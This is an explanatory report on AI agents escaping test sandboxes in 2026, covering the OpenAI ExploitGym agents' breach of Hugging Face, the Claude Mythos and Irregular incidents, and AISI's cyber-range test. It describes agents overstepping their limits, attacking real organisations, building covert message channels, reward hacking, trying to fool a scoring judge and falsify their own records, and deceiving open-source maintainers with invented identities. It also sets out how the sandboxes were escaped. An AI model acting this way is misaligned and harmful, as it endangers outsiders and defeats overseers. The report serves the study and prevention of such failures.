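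AISI ran into similar limits when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one simulation that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system.

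Part of that limit soon disappeared. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

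By September, models were no longer limited to known flaws. In an expert-led assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

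Unlike a benchmark, OpenAI's account of the browser and operating-system work gives no success rate or number of attempts. The results also come from a version with special access for security work, which most customers don't use. A browser's sandbox differs from an agent's, and OpenAI doesn't report an escape from a virtual machine. Still, a model that can take full control of a hardened operating system is a threat to any container that relies on the host's kernel. Installing every security fix no longer guarantees that a leading model has nothing to exploit, although it removes the easy and reliable routes that far weaker models can use.

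### The Claude Mythos test

In April 2026, Anthropic made public a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it was already using internally. Anthropic gave the model access to a secured sandbox computer, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. This began as a test of the model's ability but ended up showing something about its inclinations.

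The computer was meant to reach only a few approved services, much like an agent behind an allowlist. The model developed what Anthropic calls a moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit and gained broad internet access. It then notified the researcher, who was not expecting the email.

Up to that point the model had done what the user asked. It then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but technically public, which Anthropic calls a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". Publishing an exploit can itself cause harm, because anyone who finds it can try it on similar systems.

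The model did not escape from Anthropic altogether. The sandbox computer was separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without them, it couldn't have operated independently of the company. Anthropic adds that the model showed no ability to reach internal systems in this test.

A single case can't show how often a model would succeed at such an escape, or how often it would go further than asked. Anthropic is fairly confident that in this and similar incidents the model was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and that it had no hidden goal. The company reports that all the severe incidents involved early versions of the model, and that it has not seen the same kind of misbehavior in the final version.

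Anthropic nevertheless judged that Claude Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger because people hire experts for harder climbs. Similarly, users give a more capable model more access and watch it less closely, and its rare mistakes can do more damage. Anthropic had not recognized how risky the early versions were when it first used them internally. The reckless behavior occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in its automated tests.

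## How did OpenAI's agents get from a test into Hugging Face's systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes while trying to pass a hacking test OpenAI had set them. They worked together in large numbers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Nobody had told them to escape, whereas a simulated user had told Claude Mythos Preview to do so.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report gives the most detailed account of events inside the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on the agents' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

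### The test and its sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built it from 898 flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to run unauthorized code and use it to read a flag, a secret text like the one in SandboxEscapeBench. To pass, it must also have used the intended flaw and not an easier one, which a second AI agent checks by reading the record of the attempt. In the published results, agents had two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview solved the most tasks, 157, and GPT-5.5 came second with 120.

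OpenAI gave some of its agents far more time, and many ran for several days. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents installed software packages through a package mirror, which OpenAI hosted using JFrog's Artifactory software. The mirror fetched packages on request, so it had an internet connection. Many runs shared one credential for the mirror, and an agent could see traces of what other agents had fetched.

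The containers separated the agents, but the agents could still communicate through the mirror. Babcock and colleagues had listed this danger in 2016, when they called for containers that stop simultaneous tests from communicating.

### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

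Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit anything. This was a containment failure but not yet a sandbox escape.

By 26 May, agents had escaped to the internet through Artifactory, using a server-side request forgery flaw, a weakness that lets someone make a server send requests on their behalf. They relied partly on information from the notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run used a separate service that OpenAI provided for web access. They found six Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally exposed, created a repository on the site and set up a relay there for their own traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this use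 of other people's Hugging Face accounts to the July intrusion, which came more than six weeks later.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, including the notes and the forbidden internet access. The company doesn't explain in its account what the team did about it.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a flaw in how Artifactory renews access tokens to gain administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

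The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account, along with add-ons that let the agents run their own commands on the server. OpenAI took the server offline and replaced it. It also stopped giving the shared credential to new runs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

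OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The responders of 27 June had already identified the board, so the company had the information, but it hadn't reached the leaders who needed it.

The repairs replaced the faulty server, closed the known holes and erased the old messages, but agents could still reach a machine with internet access. The repairs also did not undo the training that the research model had received during the weeks when the notes and internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the model had probed beyond its permitted limits more and more often as training went on, and that this had sometimes earned it a reward.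 In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for the result.

### Out through the mirror

The new server contained the agents for less than two days. Early on 8 July, they used the server to reach a public bug-tracking page. Later that day they rebuilt the message board, this time putting messages in the names of folders on the server. In Lampson's terms this was a covert channel, because folder names weren't designed to carry messages.

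On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines around their containers. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got around them by exploiting weaknesses in Artifactory, the mirror that the controls had to allow connections to.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install packages. This design made the isolation depend on a large, complicated piece of software. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for JFrog's repaired version of that software.

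Artifactory was a clumsy way to use the internet, so the agents looked for a better place to work from. They found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. The application ran tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark that overlaps with ExploitGym. The agents gained full control of the customer's container and sent traffic through it. They did not breach Modal's own platform or reach other customers' containers.

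The agents also needed storage, so they used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, after finding the account's credential in a public archive. By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four outside services that agents had entered during the incident. In two of them, the agents only read data. The agents also used public services, such as text-sharing sites and screenshot tools, without breaking into them.

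### Three days inside Hugging Face

By then, agents in several runs had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the site and posted them to the message board.

The intrusion began early on 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure weakness, causing Hugging Face's servers to return some of their internal files when they processed it. These files contained credentials for the company's production systems, the computers that run its live service. That afternoon, agents exploited a second weakness, a template injection, which let them run commands on those computers.

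In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker, one of the programs that process datasets, to having high-level access in several clusters, the groups of servers that Hugging Face manages together. In all, they ran code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

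On 13 July, agents changed one of the private repositories and opened a draft proposal to merge the change into the main code. The proposal was closed without being merged, so the change never reached the live service. This was one of the more serious steps in the incident because attackers who can alter a company's code may also be able to reach its customers.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all of which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some operational records about searches, but no other public models or datasets were affected.

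That loss is small compared with the access the agents had. It seems to have been limited by what they were looking for, since they had already got past most of the company's defences. One agent obtained a key it could have used to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it decided not to use it that way.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had lost most of its force, because many of the agents on the message board, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped but suspects that some outside process ended their runs, so it is impossible to know how much further they would have gone.

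### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and several of these together pointed to a break-in. The company made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents but does not identify the model behind it. The company considered whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none, but not whether the attack came from a developer's internal test.

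OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff later traced it to ExploitGym runs. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage. They also used a recently published kernel flaw to break out of a container and take control of the machine running it. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says that these actions against its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

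On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

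OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the events of 19 July. But OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until nine days after it began, and did so only after calling the victim about something else.

### The part played by unsolvable tasks

The agent that started the main message board had been working on a task with no solution. It was supposed to exploit a flaw, but the program discarded the flaw's output, so an attacker could not use the flaw. The agent concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas.

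Many ExploitGym tasks may be like this. It can be hard to tell whether a given flaw can be used for an attack, and according to METR, the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 tasks in its own records, or 22%, for which no model had ever produced a correct answer.

These two figures measure different things. A task that no model has solved may be possible but very hard. OpenAI's version of the test also accepted any correct flag, however the model obtained it, so some tasks counted as solved may be impossible to solve in the way the designers intended. That could explain why OpenAI's figure is lower.

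The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as any other task. Part of the gap probably arises because agents that solve their tasks stop working and don't need help. But this also helps explain how the unsolved tasks contributed to the breach, since they left agents running for days with nothing useful to do except look for another way to pass.

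OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely abandoned a task, even when the task was impossible. The company found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. The research model had also learned to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training carried over to the improvised board, where the agents had no permission to cooperate.

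### How the agents worked together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of testing. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on the board. The next morning, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the second agent sent about a tenth of the board's assignments. Agents also worked out rules for sharing resources, such as announcing a "hold" on a file or allowing time for a "veto" before a risky step. These rules didn't always work. One agent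 waited about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the test result of the agent that ran them, and the agents recruited volunteers from among themselves for these. They usually chose agents with little budget left, but after others urged it on, one agent with a lot left also agreed, reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." METR believes that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but acknowledges that it's hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

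On 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them took part.

Many agents understood that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Ethical doubts occasionally changed an agent's behavior, although hundreds of others took part in the break-in. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another found email credentials in the hijacked Modal container and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people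 to get information), and the agent that had asked dropped it.

None of the agents alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. OpenAI had apparently not given them an obvious reporting channel. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, seemingly treating the other agents as the proper authority.

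### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI explains the incident as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. In its account, the agents went to Hugging Face to find the solutions to their tasks. Based on its own logs, Hugging Face also believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions instead of solving the tasks.

METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but thinks most wanted to learn how their runs were scored. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge that checks how an agent got its flag. They expected the judge to fail them, so their main problem became how to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face held records of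 other runs, or even the judge's own code, that would show how the scoring worked.

OpenAI hadn't included the judge in its version of the test. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had worked out. But they mistakenly believed the judge was there, and they attacked another company largely to get past it. The same belief led many agents to look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and some succeeded in small tests.

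METR's main evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents did. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
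| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or dividing up work | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

These numbers support METR's account, but not decisively. Almost as many agents mentioned solutions or records as mentioned the scorer, and an agent might want records of other attempts because they would show how the scorer worked. METR says the two motives were often hard to separate, and it did not have time to check the labels in detail. The sample also includes only agents that joined an attack already under way, and those that started it may have had other reasons.

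However, METR's account, that the agents were interested in the scorer, explains why they kept going, while OpenAI's account, that they were simply searching for answers, does not. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case Hugging Face had no genuine solution for them to steal. They could also already produce the flags.

According to both accounts, the agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that METR read in August show that many agents knew they were cheating, though Fortune had suggested in July that the models may not have thought of their work that way.

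### What METR was able to examine

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is unusually good evidence for the period from 7 to 13 July.

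But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, officially 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They didn't examine the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response. They also couldn't run experiments on how the research model would behave in other situations, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

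OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It also says it worried that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

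The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model lied but can't rule it out. Relying on the model weakens the negative findings most, such as the finding that no agent alerted a human, because the investigators were unlikely to notice a case that the model had missed.

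METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's account is the only source for what staff knew in May and why they let the run continue on 27 June.

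## In what other ways have sandboxes failed?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a server to get from their test onto the internet. In most of the other failures that came to light in summer 2026, the agent used a connection that was already open. Some testers had unknowingly connected a simulated network to the internet. Others had allowed a service that the agent found another use for, or had deliberately turned on internet access. An agent can also find a flaw in the sandbox, write a file that a trusted program outside then acts on, or pick up credentials that another agent has left behind.

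### Open internet access by mistake

After OpenAI's 21 July announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, they found a fourth in records the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

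Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built all the tests involved. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret text, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

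Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious harm. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the right target without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, copied chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. It recognised that the site was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it.

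During a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 harmed real people it had never heard of. It read a document that told a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that check new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's live database.

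In the other two cases, the model had lost its target. An internal research model was partway through its task when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command for giving up from working. It then found a password on a stranger's machine, took control of the system and read one person's private information.

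Anthropic did not learn of any of these incidents through a complaint. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations from the first review. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident in that review dated from April.

Irregular's tests also led to incidents involving two other developers. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). This model had also been told that it had no internet access. It exploited a basic weakness, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data.

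Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta blamed the internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was not satisfied with that explanation and also questioned Meta's own sandboxing and monitoring.

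Several of these attacks probably hit the same company. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers checked the fictional name but missed a little-known real domain, which models from more than one customer then attacked. Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" on the site it broke into, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there.

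Irregular argues that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. That conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each incident it disclosed in July involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The difference matters in practice because a better check on names would have protected the company with the unlucky domain, but only a closed network would have also protected the security vendor and the company that the research model found by scanning.

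### Services that the sandbox allows

An allowlist can fail even when it works as its makers intended, as one did when Claude Cowork leaked a user's files. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used an open connection to cheat on a test.

The security firm Frontier Security reported the case in August 2026. It was testing how well Kimi could defend computer systems, in an environment it had built with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the environment allowed some outgoing traffic, including connections to GitHub. Kimi explored the environment and found the connection. The Next Web (2026) reports that it then downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution. Kimi attacked nobody, so the only harm was to the test result.

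Kimi did not defeat any barrier, so this was a containment failure and not a sandbox escape, although news reports described it as a model breaking out of its sandbox. Frontier and AISI also disagreed about who had left the connection open. Frontier called it a leak in the sandbox. According to Insurance Journal (2026), AISI, which took no part in the test, told reporters that its tool had no inherent vulnerability and that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it. If Frontier never meant to allow access to GitHub, this case is like Irregular's, in which somebody also left a connection open by mistake.

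Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded from the incident that Kimi lacks the internal guardrails of its American rivals. The incident is weak evidence for that, because Claude models have also gone looking for a coding test's answers. Moonshot did not disclose the incident or immediately comment on Frontier's report.

### A flaw in the sandbox itself

GitHub was also the destination in a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion, but here the sandbox was supposed to block access to GitHub. OpenAI had given an internal model a problem from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to shrink the training adjustments towards the end of a run, which improved the result significantly.

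The model then had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's staff had told it to report its results only in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The contest's public rules called for results to be submitted on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The model followed the contest's rules. Because the sandbox blocked outside sites, the model searched for a weakness and found one in about an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It then posted its work to the public project as pull request 287.

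Unlike Kimi's case, this was a true sandbox escape. It did little harm, since all that got out was a research result that should have stayed in Slack. The worrying part is the model's persistence when it was blocked. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop at such limits and return to the user, whereas this one often kept trying. A hole in a sandbox can therefore go unnoticed for a long time if the models inside give up easily. The sandbox's good record with those models is weak evidence that it will contain a more persistent one.

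### Files that trusted programs act on

The next mechanism needs no outgoing connection. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes how, over several months, researchers at the security company Pillar Security found ways past the security boundaries of all four coding agents they studied: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

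Cursor and the others let an agent change files in the project folder and protect the rest of the computer. Programs outside the sandbox read those files all the time, so a file can do harm without leaving the folder, contrary to what this design assumes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* gives the examples of an editor extension that looks for the project's Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and a tool that scans the project's version history. Such programs have the user's full access, and an agent can influence them by writing the files they read.

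In the web shop, the editor may act on a file in the folder even if the programmer hasn't run anything. Reading the agent's new checkout code before running it is sensible, but it doesn't help here.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and Pillar's findings involve no known victims. The Next Web reports that makers have issued patches, although Google downgraded the two findings about its own tools. The patches close the routes Pillar found, but the general weakness is harder to remove because every new extension that reads the project folder is another trusted program that an agent might be able to influence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that most sandbox designs do not yet adequately address this problem.

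The agent's intent also makes little difference, because prompt injection could get an otherwise obedient agent to write the file. The agent might have no reason to treat the file as unusual.

### Open internet access on purpose

AISI's own testers had a more serious case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models attempted the challenges in a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and that boundary held. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

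That left only the wording of the task to protect outsiders. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It didn't tell them what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI was therefore relying on the models to work out for themselves that strangers were off limits.

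AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files containing malicious code, and planted hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them.

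The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects outside the test and that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had not been monitoring the test itself in real time.

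As in ExploitGym, apparently impossible tasks contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. But AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

An explicit instruction might have helped, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's earlier run in Irregular's test and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already close to doing harm, so a clear rule at the start of a task might work better. Still, an instruction that loses this much of its effect within three turns is not a reliable limit for a run that lasts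 hundreds of turns.

### Credentials and messages that agents share

Testers usually treat each run as a separate event, but agents in different runs can communicate. In July, OpenAI's agents did this by leaving messages on a package mirror. Agents in AISI's test used GitHub, which AISI didn't own. One of them posted public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found these and used them.

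GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly visible, and used it while looking for a way into the simulated network. The agents ran in separate virtual machines, which would usually count as isolation, but they could still cooperate because they could all reach the same public website. OpenAI reports no real-world effect from Sol's use of the token or from its other unauthorised action, in which it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that anyone outside connected to it.

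Material that agents leave behind can also persist inside a developer's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI model from the same family as Astra found material from a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. A signing key is the secret that a server uses to mark credentials as genuine. The model used the material to create a new administrator credential for itself, without repeating the work that had exposed the key.

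Independent researchers may have found more examples. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 a group called the Nightingale collective identified several websites where agents had posted messages and shared data with one another. The agents seemed to be OpenAI's, but that attribution is less certain than the companies' accounts of their own tests. If the agents were OpenAI's, the company can't remove the channel by resetting its sandboxes, because the messages are on other people's sites.

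Agents can do the same damage without communicating with each other. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task and the same open connection, made the same mistake and attacked the same company. Anthropic found no sign that any of them tried to coordinate.

### Misconfiguration or model behavior?

Some of those involved have blamed the test environments. Irregular says its case reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behavior, because the real site's security was so poor that most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about capabilities, but the poor security doesn't explain why the models attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

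Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July it described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, or reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, or pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

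The new judgement rests largely on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic took each piece of output the model had received and showed it, without the history, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the output probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it once noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but it then talked itself out of believing the site was real.

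Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, and edited what it had just seen. With stronger evidence that the site was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It gave up the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. This suggests that a false belief was not the whole cause, because weakening the belief should then have changed the behavior.

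A business registration record made no difference to Opus 4.7, which already believed that its target was real. It acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays with or without the record. A banner on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model did nothing beyond reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So the lack of rules in the original prompt mattered a great deal. But the model almost never questioned whether it had permission, and when the investigators pressed it on who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

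The research model had looked the most reassuring in July, because it stopped once it identified its target as a real company. But it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so it may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it took that option every time within four turns of losing its target. This small change to the harness would probably have prevented the attack.

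These experiments are limited because the edited transcripts contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it, and because Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the results. The evidence from the model's internal activity is weaker still. Anthropic detected a signal meaning "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, but the tool it used sometimes produces false output. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

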